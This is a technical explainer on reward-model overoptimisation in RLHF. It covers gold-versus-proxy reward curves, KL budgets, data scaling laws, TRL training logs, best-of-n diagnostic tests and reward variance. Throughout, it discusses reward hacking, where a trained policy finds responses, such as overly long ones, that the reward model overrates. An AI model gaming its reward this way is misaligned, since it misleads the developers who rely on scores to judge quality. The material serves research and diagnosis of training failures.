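The idea of plotting gold reward against KL divergence comes mainly from Gao and colleagues. Having people judge quality at every point on a curve would have been very expensive, so they used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as a stand-in. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team held out 10% for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Most experiments started from a 1.2-billion-parameter supervised model, which the team optimised against each proxy with PPO or best-of-n sampling. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except for one set.

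The gold reward rose at first, then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and the starting model's average reward set to zero, these curves fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. (The original notation is α and β, but that β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) $a$ describes how fast quality improves early on, and $b$ describes how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. The formula for RL can't be right very close to zero, because its slope there is infinite.

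For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$. For RL it is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. A little algebra then gives the share of the peak gain at other distances:

| KL divergence, as a multiple of its value at the peak | RL | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 60% | 44% |
| 1/4 | 85% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% |
| 4 | 61% | 0% |

According to the RL formula, a policy that stops at a quarter of the ideal KL divergence loses 15% of the maximum gain, while one that reaches four times the ideal loses 39%. The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so the KL divergence doesn't need to match the ideal exactly.

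Policies gained more gold reward when the reward model was larger. In the RL runs, $a$ was about the same for every reward model size and $b$ fell smoothly as size increased, so the gold reward peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. With illustrative values, if $a$ is 1, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79. More data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance at any size. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold reward, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. A 6B policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2B policy and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

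Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same result. Best-of-n sampling gains almost as much reward as is theoretically possible for its KL divergence. That divergence is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.84 nats for n = 16, and the best of 16 Gaussian scores is on average 1.77σ above the mean, against a limit of 1.92σ. PPO changes the policy step by step, and some of those changes have little to do with the reward. A KL budget that suits best-of-n sampling is therefore probably too small for PPO. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak.

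### Does a KL penalty do more than stop the run early?

Gao and colleagues repeated the PPO run with several KL penalties for one pairing, a 1.2B policy with a 1.2B reward model. At the same KL divergence, a policy trained with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than an unpenalised one, but its gold reward was no better. The penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL divergence but did not change the curve of gold reward against KL divergence, so it affected quality much as stopping the run early would.

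This is surprising because, in the Gaussian model, more proxy reward per nat would have raised the gold reward too. The extra proxy reward in these runs must have come from errors in the reward model. If that holds generally, a large penalty has the same effect as a short run, and a team whose policy has drifted too far can simply go back to an earlier checkpoint.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this finding. Gao and colleagues saw some evidence that it was particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO also limits each update, which slows the drift from the starting model even without a KL penalty. Another algorithm, or PPO with larger steps, might benefit more from a penalty.

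The study is also limited because its gold reward comes from another model in the same GPT-3 family as the proxies, so a mistake that both make would not show up as a loss. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. It scored the best of 100, about a tornado, at −0.34, but it scored the best of 30,000, about a pothole, at 0.55, above the sponge. The response with the higher gold score always won, so the labels also had none of the noise that is common in human labels.

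### The same shape elsewhere

Later experiments with other methods showed the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied DPO (direct preference optimisation) and two relatives, IPO and SLiC. These methods train the policy directly on a fixed set of preference pairs, with no separate reward model. They still have a β, and the difference between the policy's and the reference model's log probabilities serves as an implicit reward. The team trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters on the Reddit summarisation data with seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

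Win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell. When β allowed the policy to move far, the best checkpoint often came after only 25% of the first pass through the data. The 1B models moved furthest and did worst, and IPO was less prone to the problem than the other two methods. The RL formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates with about half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. There is therefore good evidence that win rates rise and then fall, but much less for the logarithm in the formula.

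The cause may be different in these methods, because nothing scores new responses during training and the loss depends only on the responses in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a prompt with three possible responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever A and B are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them 50% reaches this minimum, but so does a policy that always answers with C, which no one judged.

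Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 policies to write stories, using new responses generated throughout training. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge model picked one, and a DPO update followed. A separate 32B model, trained on Reddit votes, provided the gold ratings. With a 4B judge that reasoned before answering, a 4B policy's gold Elo (a rating like those in chess) peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would beat the final one about 85% of the time.

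The recipe behind this judge had reached 83.2% agreement with the gold model on held-out pairs of human-written stories, so the Gaussian calculation would have predicted a large and lasting gain. A 4B judge that answered without reasoning was less accurate on such pairs, yet its policy peaked at 961. Accuracy on existing text is evidently a poor guide to how well a judge will rate what the policy learns to write. However, the gold model agreed with the Reddit votes on only 79% of pairs, and no one has checked its ratings of the policies' stories against people's ratings.

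### How the amount of preference data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the KL budget, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The argument assumes a large pool of responses whose gold rewards are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. A fraction $p$ of the pool is relevant to any given prompt. The KL budget limits the gain to σ√(2K), for the same reason as before. The data also limit it. $M$ comparisons involve at most 2$M$ different responses, of which at most 2$pM$ on average are relevant to the prompt. Nothing is known about the other relevant responses, so choosing one of them gives no gain on average.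 The best of $m$ Gaussian draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean, so the data limit the gain to about σ√(2 ln(2pM)). The gain can't exceed the lower of these two limits.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-chosen dataset can come within a factor of √2 of this limit when both the data and the budget are large. The dataset contains comparisons of every pair within a small group of responses, which reveals their full ranking. Noisy labels increase the amount of data needed before the law applies, but don't change its form.

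A 70B Nemotron reward model supplied the gold scores. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 600 responses, or 300 pairs, for each of 1,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. The team trained proxy reward models with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. It then applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached.

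| Formula fitted to the peak gain (0.6B proxies, best-of-n, noiseless labels) | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The returns to data clearly diminish very fast. It is less certain that the law should include the square root. For the 0.6B proxies, the difference between the top two rows is not significant, and with noisy labels log M fits slightly better. For the 1.7B and 4B proxies, the square root fits significantly better when the labels are noiseless. Each of these fits is based on ten reward models.

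The experiment also confounds $M$ with the number of prompts, because the team increased $M$ by adding prompts and kept the number of comparisons per prompt at 300. The smallest dataset covered just two prompts. Some of the improvement may have come from the variety of prompts, so a team that collects more comparisons on its existing prompts may see less improvement.

More importantly for RLHF, Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy in these experiments. Besides best-of-n sampling, they tested the closed-form optimum by weighting each of the 8,192 sampled responses by exp(reward/β), which is what perfect RL would do within that sample. The test leaves out the wasted movement of real PPO updates and the chance that the policy will find strange responses that the supervised model would almost never write. They list policy training and human preferences as future work.

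### What this means for a KL budget

According to the theory, the KL budget should grow in step with ln(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one lets the policy exploit errors without any further gain. Because the logarithm grows slowly, doubling the number of comparisons justifies only 0.7 more nats, and multiplying it by ten justifies 2.3.

The law is less useful for choosing the budget, because $p$ is unknown. With 30,000 comparisons, ln(pM) is 10.3 if every response in the data is relevant to every prompt, and 3.4 if one in a thousand is. PPO uses KL divergence inefficiently, so the practical figure is higher by an unknown amount. The fits also concern the height of the peak rather than the distance at which it occurred, so the budget rule has been tested less than the law it comes from.

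New comparisons on the policy's own responses may help more than the law suggests, because they cover the responses on which the reward model is most likely to be wrong. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of dividing a run that covers a distance $d$ into $k$ equal stretches and training a new reward model for each. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, the gain increases by $b\,d\ln k$. Splitting a run that would have ended at peak gain into two stretches would therefore raise the gain by 69%. They did not test this prediction, and it can't hold for very large $k$.

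The surest way to find the right distance is to measure it, for example by saving checkpoints as the KL divergence passes 1, 4, 16 and 64 nats and comparing each with the supervised model. If the RL formula is roughly right and the peak lies within that range, the best of these checkpoints will have at least 94% of the peak gain.

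## Telling the causes apart from training logs and best-of-n samples

When an evaluation has ruled out a useful gain, the team can usually narrow down the cause without retraining. The training logs show how far the policy moved from the supervised model, measured by KL divergence, and how much its reward model score rose. Best-of-n sampling shows whether the reward model can pick out the better responses among those the supervised model already writes. The team needs both because score and KL divergence rise together in good runs, in runs with a weak reward model and in runs with reward hacking.

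### What to log

TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for this kind of training, logs most of the useful quantities under names that depend on the algorithm. The names below come from its current documentation pages, *PPO Trainer*, *RLOO Trainer* and *GRPO Trainer*.

| Quantity | PPO | RLOO and GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward-model score | `objective/scores` | `reward` |
| Penalised reward | `objective/rlhf_reward` | none |
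| KL divergence from the reference model | `objective/kl` | `kl`, only if β is not zero |
| Entropy (how varied the policy's choices are) | `policy/entropy_avg`, `objective/entropy` | `entropy` |
| Probability ratio between updates | `val/ratio` | none |
| Share of updates that hit the clipping limit | `policy/clipfrac_avg` | `clip_ratio/region_mean` |
| Response length | none | `completions/mean_length` |
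| Responses that end properly | `val/num_eos_tokens`, a count | 1 minus `completions/clipped_ratio` |

Hugging Face recommends watching the penalised reward because training maximises it. For diagnosis, the raw score and the penalty are more useful separately. Dividing the gap between the raw and penalised reward by β gives the KL divergence per response. If the raw score is 3.0, the penalised reward is 2.6 and β is 0.05 (TRL's default for PPO), the KL divergence is 8 nats. Comparing this value with the logged KL is a quick way to tell whether the log reports KL per response or per token.

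If the penalised reward stays above the raw score, the measured KL divergence is negative, which usually means the sampling settings are wrong. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, an older page, gives top-k sampling as one cause. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable tokens, so the policy can lower a token's probability and still produce it. A token with 30% probability under the reference model and 10% under the policy contributes ln(0.1/0.3), or −1.1 nats. The penalty then becomes a bonus, and the policy can raise its reward by making the KL estimate more negative. A minimum response length can have the same effect. GRPO's KL estimate can never be negative, so it can't reveal this fault.

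GRPO users may have no KL reading, because TRL sets β to zero for GRPO by default and logs `kl` only when β is nonzero. Setting β to 0.000001 should turn the log on with almost no KL penalty, but it requires keeping the reference model in memory. GRPO's figure is also an average per token, so multiplying it by the response length gives the KL for the whole response.

Published thresholds for KL divergence are only rough guides. The FAQ recommends staying between 0 and 10 nats. RLHF Book describes a gradual rise to between 2 and 5 as healthy, and a value that exceeds 10 or stays at zero as unhealthy, but it calls these ranges illustrative. No single threshold can suit every task, because 10 nats is 0.2 per token for a 50-token summary and 0.01 per token for a 1,000-token answer.

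The two entropy figures that TRL logs for PPO can move in opposite directions. `objective/entropy` sums the negative log probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so it grows with length. If responses lengthen from 30 to 50 tokens while the average per token falls from 1.5 to 1.0 nats, `objective/entropy` rises from 45 to 50, even though the policy has become less varied. `policy/entropy_avg` is an average per token, so it doesn't rise just because responses get longer.

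The probability ratio compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch. It should stay near 1, and values such as 2 or 0.1 mean the updates are too drastic. `policy/approxkl_avg` also compares successive versions of the policy. People sometimes confuse it with `objective/kl`, which measures the total distance from the reference model.

Whether responses end properly can affect the score. TRL can subtract a fixed amount from the score of any response that lacks an end-of-text token, and the documentation recommends this. With a penalty of 1, reducing the share of unfinished responses from 40% to 5% raises the average score by 0.35, even if the reward model rates the text no higher. Dividing PPO's count of end tokens by the number of responses gives the share that finished, but only if padding uses a different token. The settings that the FAQ recommended used the same token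 for both.

The logs for RLOO and GRPO also include `reward_std`, the standard deviation of the reward over the whole batch, which mixes the spread within prompts with differences between prompts. In two samples on the PPO page, a summary of a post about a noisy mother scores 6.84 and a summary of a post about falling for a friend scores 3.92. Those scores don't show which summary is better, because some posts may get higher scores whatever the summary. The useful spread can be measured by scoring several responses to each prompt and taking the standard deviation within each prompt.

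Reading the sample responses that TRL saves during the run also helps. The summary that scored 3.92 leaves out the writer's girlfriend, an omission that no curve would show. Cut-off answers and leftover template text are also easy to spot in the samples.

### Judging checkpoints along the run

The training logs contain no win rates, and the final checkpoint's win rate doesn't show whether an earlier checkpoint was better. A policy that reached 62% halfway through training and then fell back to 50% ends with the same win rate as one that never improved, but in the first case the team already has a better model saved.

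To tell these causes apart, the team should judge five or six checkpoints against the supervised model on the same prompts, ideally spaced by how far the policy has moved. When Gao and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. At that rate, six checkpoints taken at even step intervals from a run that ended at 36 nats would be at about 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 nats, which covers the range well. With a penalty, the KL divergence may level off early and leave the later checkpoints nearly identical, so the team should use the KL log to choose them.

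TRL's PPO trainer saves a checkpoint every 500 steps by default. A 400-step run therefore saves no intermediate checkpoints unless you set a shorter interval before it starts.

Judging several checkpoints also makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. Suppose six checkpoints are all as good as the supervised model, and the team judges each against it on 500 prompts. If the results were independent, the highest of the six win rates would average about 53%. The team should therefore test the best checkpoint again on new prompts. To confirm that quality fell later in the run, it can compare the best checkpoint directly with the last one.

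### What the patterns suggest

| Raw score | KL divergence | Win rate along the run | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat from early on | Flat from early on | Near 50% | KL penalty too large, or scores that hardly differ |
| Still rising at the end | Still rising at the end | Near 50%, or starting to rise | Too little training |
| Rises clearly | Rises | Near 50% throughout | Weak reward model, or reward hacking |
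| Rises throughout | Rises throughout | Rises, then falls | Overoptimisation |
| Flat | Rises | Near 50% or below | Noisy updates, or a bug |

A win rate that rises and then falls is fairly conclusive if the fall repeats on new prompts. Each of the other patterns has more than one explanation.

**The score and KL are both flat.** In the Gaussian model, the policy's KL settles at σ²/(2β²) nats, where σ is the spread of scores within a prompt and β is the KL penalty coefficient. Only the ratio of σ to β matters, so a large penalty and a very small spread of scores are the same problem. For example, a run with a σ of 1 and a β of 2.5 settles at 0.08 nats, and so does a run with a σ of 0.02 and a β of 0.05. Scores in the wrong order are a different problem, which best-of-n sampling can detect because it depends on the order of the scores and not their size.

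The updates may also be too small to move the policy. Comparing the penalty (β times the KL divergence) with the rise in the raw score can reveal this. In the Gaussian model, the penalty is exactly half of the gain once the policy has converged. The share may be higher in real training, where some of the policy's movement doesn't raise the score. If the score has risen by 0.05 and the policy has moved 0.02 nats with β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.001, or 2% of the gain. Something other than the penalty is then limiting the policy, most likely a very low learning rate, in which case `policy/approxkl_avg` should also be close to zero.

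**Curves that level off late.** By default, TRL's PPO trainer lowers the learning rate linearly to zero. If the distance the policy moves at each step is proportional to the learning rate, the last quarter of the steps covers only a sixteenth of the total distance. Both curves then flatten near the end, even if the policy could still improve. A plateau is evidence of too large a penalty only if it starts while the learning rate is still high.

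**Score and KL still rising.** If the score has risen by only a small fraction of σ, more training will probably help, because even a good reward model could not yet have produced a detectable gain. If the score has already risen by 2σ and the win rate is still 50%, too little training is an unlikely explanation, and the reward model is the first thing to check.

**If score and KL rise but win rate stays flat,** either the reward model can't recognise better responses, or it can but the policy has found another way to score highly. The best-of-n test is the main way to distinguish the two, though length and entropy offer further clues. RLHF Book treats a continuous increase in length as a sign of length hacking, and a fall in entropy to zero as a sign that the policy has collapsed onto a few responses.

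Length can also grow because of how the code averages the loss. Giving every token in the batch equal weight lets long responses influence the update more, which may encourage longer answers, while giving every response equal weight makes each token in a short response count for more, which can encourage shorter ones. You can find out whether the reward model favours length by checking whether the responses it scores highest are longer than the others for the same prompt.

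### The best-of-n test

The test needs no training. With 500 prompts, it takes 8,500 responses from the supervised model.

1. Take the held-out prompts from the main evaluation.
2. For each prompt, draw 16 responses from the supervised model at the usual temperature and length limit, plus one more to serve as the opponent.
3. Score the 16 with the reward model, using the same template as in training, and keep the one with the highest score.
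4. Have the judge compare that response with the opponent in both orders.
5. Calculate the win rate and its margin of error in the same way as for the policy.
6. Record the average score of the responses kept, the spread of scores within each prompt, and the average length of the kept and discarded responses.

The Gaussian model predicts the win rate. If the reward model is 60% accurate, the response it ranks highest of 16 is about 0.31 × 1.77 = 0.55 standard deviations above average in gold reward, and should beat a random response about 65% of the time. The other figures in this table come from the same calculation.

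| Reward model's accuracy | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 58% | 60% |
| 60% | 59% | 65% | 70% |
| 70% | 67% | 78% | 85% |
| 80% | 74% | 88% | 94% |
| 100% | 80% | 94% | 98% |

Nobody has measured these figures, and judge errors will bring the observed win rates closer to 50%. If the result is borderline, comparing the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored one gives a stronger contrast, raising the expected win rate to about 79% for a reward model with 60% accuracy.

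An easy way to check the scoring code is to use the reward model itself as the judge. It should prefer the response kept from 16 samples to the opponent's response on about 94% of prompts. All 17 responses come from the same model, so each is equally likely to score highest, and the opponent has a 1 in 17 chance of winning. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the win rate can't exceed n/(n+1), which is 94.1% for 16 samples. A much lower figure means that many responses are identical or that the code is scoring them incorrectly.

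Beirami and colleagues show that the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, ln n − (n−1)/n (1.84 nats for 16 samples), is only an upper bound, although many papers treated it as exact. If a model has only two possible responses, each with a probability of 50%, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many samples are drawn. For longer responses the formula is nearly exact. If no response has a probability above 1 in 100,000, the error for 16 samples is less than 0.005 nats.

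### What the result means

If best-of-16 does not beat a single sample, the reward model may be at fault, or the 16 samples may have contained nothing better to choose, as happens when the supervised model writes nearly identical answers. To find out which, the team can have a strong language model pick the best of the 16 and then have a different judge compare that choice with a single sample. If the choice wins clearly, better responses were available and the reward model missed them. If it wins only half the time, there is probably little room for improvement on these prompts, at least among responses the supervised model is likely to write.

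If best-of-16 wins and the policy does not, the problem is probably in the training, and the raw scores can help narrow down the cause. For example, if the supervised model's responses average 0 and the best-of-16 responses average 1.8, a policy that averages 0.3 has achieved little of the available improvement. This suggests a large penalty, too little training or a bug. A policy that averages 3.5 but wins only half its comparisons has almost certainly found responses that the reward model overrates.

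Raw scores are better than KL divergence for comparing PPO with best-of-n sampling, because PPO needs much more KL divergence to reach the same score. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, PPO at first also needed a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward. A slightly lower win rate for PPO at the same raw score is therefore normal, but a much lower one suggests reward hacking.

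### What best-of-n sampling can't detect

Best-of-n sampling can choose only from what the supervised model writes, while reinforcement learning can make very rare responses common. Gao and colleagues drew up to 60,000 samples per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 10 nats from the supervised model. Reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion samples. A reward model can therefore pass the best-of-n test and still give high scores to strange responses that a policy will find later in training. Passing the test is a good enough reason to start a run, but the team still needs to judge checkpoints during it.

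A failed test also doesn't prove that reinforcement learning can't help. The 16 responses may be too similar for the reward model to rank, while a policy that moves further from the supervised model may produce responses that differ enough. This explanation seems less likely than a weak reward model, but a team could check it by scoring some much better responses, such as answers from a stronger model, alongside the supervised model's own.

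Comparing win rates at several values of n gives some warning of overoptimisation. A pool of 64 responses can be split into four groups of 16 or sixteen groups of 4, so most of the extra work is judging. If the win rate rises from 4 to 16 samples and then falls at 64, the reward model's highest scores are unreliable even for responses from a model that wasn't trained against it. A policy that is trained against it will probably start to overoptimise early.

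The judge can also share a bias with the reward model. If both favour long answers, best-of-n sampling will appear to work even if the chosen responses are no better, so the response lengths are worth recording. The length correction for win rates applies here too.

### Bugs that look like one of the causes

If best-of-16 wins easily, the penalty is small and the run was long, but the policy's score hardly rises, a bug is a serious possibility. RLHF Book lists several bugs that let training run normally while the policy learns the wrong thing. For example, the code may attach the score to the last position in a padded array instead of the last token of the response. The policy then receives little or no useful feedback, and the logs resemble those of a run with a flat reward.

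Another bug is using old log probabilities as if they were current. The ratio between updates then stays at 1 and clipping never happens. A ratio of 1 is normal if each batch gets a single update, which is TRL's default for RLOO and GRPO, but suspicious under TRL's PPO defaults, which make four passes over each batch. Including prompt tokens or padding in the loss is also a common mistake. Part of every update then goes towards text unrelated to the quality of the response, so the KL divergence may rise without the score rising.

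Many teams generate responses with vLLM because it is faster, but even when the code is correct, vLLM can assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens than the training software does. Hugging Face warns that this mismatch biases the updates and can destabilise training, and TRL's GRPO trainer corrects for it by default. Comparing the two engines' log probabilities on the same responses shows how large the mismatch is.

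A published run that is known to work is a useful control. Hugging Face publishes the command and logs for a 1B summarisation run in which GPT-4o mini preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7% of the time and the supervised model's 33.0%. If a team reproduces a similar gain, its installation probably works. The team can then swap in its own model, data and reward model one at a time until the gain disappears.

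The control should use the same options as the failed run, because some bugs appear only with certain options. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes an error in TRL's GRPO code that applied the wrong probability ratio when correcting the KL term, but only with sequence-level importance sampling turned on. Bajaj reports that the loss and reward curves looked normal, and that a contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with a published specification. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher and does not measure how much the error harmed the resulting policies.

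## When the reward model is too weak

A reward model can be weak in two ways. It may rank responses wrongly, so that a higher score rarely means a better response. Or it may rank them correctly but give them almost the same score, so that training has little to work with. In the Gaussian model used earlier, one formula covers both. The best policy for a KL coefficient β raises the gold reward by

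$$\frac{\rho\,\sigma}{\beta}$$

of its own standard deviations. As before, ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold rewards, and σ is the spread of scores within a prompt.

Suppose β is 0.05 and a reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly, but the standard deviation (σ) of its scores for any one prompt is only 0.02. Best-of-16 sampling would still win about 88% of comparisons with the supervised model, but the trained policy would stop 0.08 nats from that model and win only about 59%. If σ were 1 but the reward model ranked only 52% of pairs correctly, the policy could move much further from the supervised model, but after 2 nats it would still win only about 54%.

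### What benchmark accuracy leaves out

Benchmarks for reward models mostly report accuracy, the share of cases in which the better response gets the higher score. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether they are too close together. Dividing every score difference by 1,000, for example, would leave accuracy unchanged.

A reward model can also score well on a benchmark but rank the policy's responses poorly, because benchmark responses usually come from many different models and are easier to tell apart than responses from a single policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one reward model correctly ranked 76.2% of off-policy pairs, which came from an existing dataset, but only 58.7% of on-policy pairs, which came from the supervised model itself. In the Gaussian model, those accuracies correspond to correlations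 of 0.73 and 0.27. The policy would need about seven times as much KL divergence to reach a given win rate at a correlation of 0.27 as at 0.73.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of how a reward model scores equally good responses. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) splits accuracy into discriminative ability, which concerns pairs that differ in quality, and specificity, which concerns pairs of equal quality. A reward model can correctly rank every pair that differs in quality and still give equally good responses different scores. Training a policy on it will partly optimize for those meaningless differences, so a wide spread of scores is not always useful.

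### Why similar scores slow training down

Razin and colleagues call the spread of scores for one prompt the reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The reward variance, σ², is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn independently from the policy. It depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because only responses the policy is likely to generate affect it much.

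When a reward model gives responses similar scores, the policy's gradient is small. A language model turns numbers called logits into probabilities. Suppose a policy has one logit for each of two possible responses and gives each response a probability of 50%. The gradient of the average score with respect to the better response's logit is that response's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. With scores of 1 and 0, the gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With scores of 0.51 and 0.49, it is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, or 50 times smaller.

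A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will stay slow, because the gradient might grow quickly. Razin and colleagues ruled this out by showing that the higher derivatives also shrink when reward variance is low. Their main theorem puts a lower limit on the time the policy needs to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount:

$$\text{time} \;\ge\; C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

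The constant $C$ depends on the size of the improvement, the KL coefficient, the maximum response length and the network. The limit applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy. If the average variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer, and the actual slowdown may be worse.

A second theorem shows that a reward model's accuracy guarantees little about how quickly a policy learns from it. Suppose a prompt has 100 possible responses, one of them excellent. A reward model that ranks all 100 correctly can give nearly identical scores to every response the policy is likely to write, which can make training arbitrarily slow. Another reward model might score the excellent response far above the rest but rank the other 99 in exactly the wrong order. It gets only 99 of the 4,950 pairs right, or 2%, but the policy learns the excellent response quickly if it already writes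 that response occasionally. Razin and colleagues conclude that at almost any level of accuracy some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, not that accurate reward models are bad for training.

The theorems assume exact gradients and very small steps. The second also assumes a simplified policy with a separate logit for every whole response. Real training estimates gradients from a few samples, so it took experiments to show whether the effect matters in practice.

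### The Pythia experiments

Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on 10,000 demonstrations and used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on about 33,000 prompts each, varying the share of prompts whose response pairs came from the supervised model from 100% to 0%. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. ArmoRM labelled all the pairs.

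A sixth reward model was the gold reward with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the training prompts. This preserved the ranking of responses to each prompt, so the model's accuracy was perfect.

To put all the reward models on the same scale, the team used each model to score 10 responses to each of 500 prompts, then divided the model's rewards by the standard deviation of its 5,000 scores. The reward variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of the total variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt, rather than differences between prompts.

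| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect accuracy, shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

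The team trained policies with RLOO on 8,284 other prompts, three times for each reward model. The perfectly accurate reward model with shrunken scores raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did. Surprisingly, training on a proxy reward model worked better for the first couple of epochs than training on the gold reward directly. With longer training, the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. The one consistent benefit of accuracy was that policies trained on more accurate reward models typically needed less KL divergence to reach the same gold reward.

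The next table gives the Pearson correlation between each property of the reward models and the rise in gold reward after one epoch, in the main experiment and three variations. The last column uses the average of reward variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both kinds of pairs.

| Experiment | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy together |
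|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each is computed from only six reward models, so it must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. Reward variance alone passes that test only in the main experiment, and the combined measure passes in two of the four. In the main experiment, the five trained reward models rank in exactly the same order by reward variance as by on-policy accuracy, so comparing them can't show which mattered. Only the artificial reward model and the gold reward break this pattern. The negative correlations for accuracy depend heavily on the artificial model, which combines perfect accuracy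 with the lowest variance.

The team's experiments had other limits. They all used a reward model in place of people's preferences, the largest policies had about 3 billion parameters, and the main runs covered the prompts only three times. (These runs lasted six epochs, but with two responses per prompt, each epoch in TRL covered half of the prompts.) A short run favours reward models that a policy can learn from quickly. Accuracy would probably matter more in a much longer run.

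### The best reward model depends on the policy

Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models. The table gives the rise in gold reward for the three smallest policies, along with each reward model's score on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
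| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

Each policy did best with a different reward model, but some of the leads are fragile. With GRPO instead of RLOO, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its advantage on Llama-3.2-1B, and all four reward models finished within the margin of error. Differences between reward models were also tiny for the 3B Instruct policy.

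High reward variance is not enough on its own. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, 0.474 for Pythia-1B. But its on-policy accuracy was only 64%, and the gold reward rose by just 0.108, the smallest increase of the four.

The policy can also cause low reward variance. With the same four reward models, variance was 0.50 to 0.64 for a Llama-3.2-1B model fine-tuned for the study and 0.26 to 0.34 for Meta's Instruct version, which also gained much less. A model that has had extensive preference training probably writes more uniform responses, so replacing the reward model may not help much.

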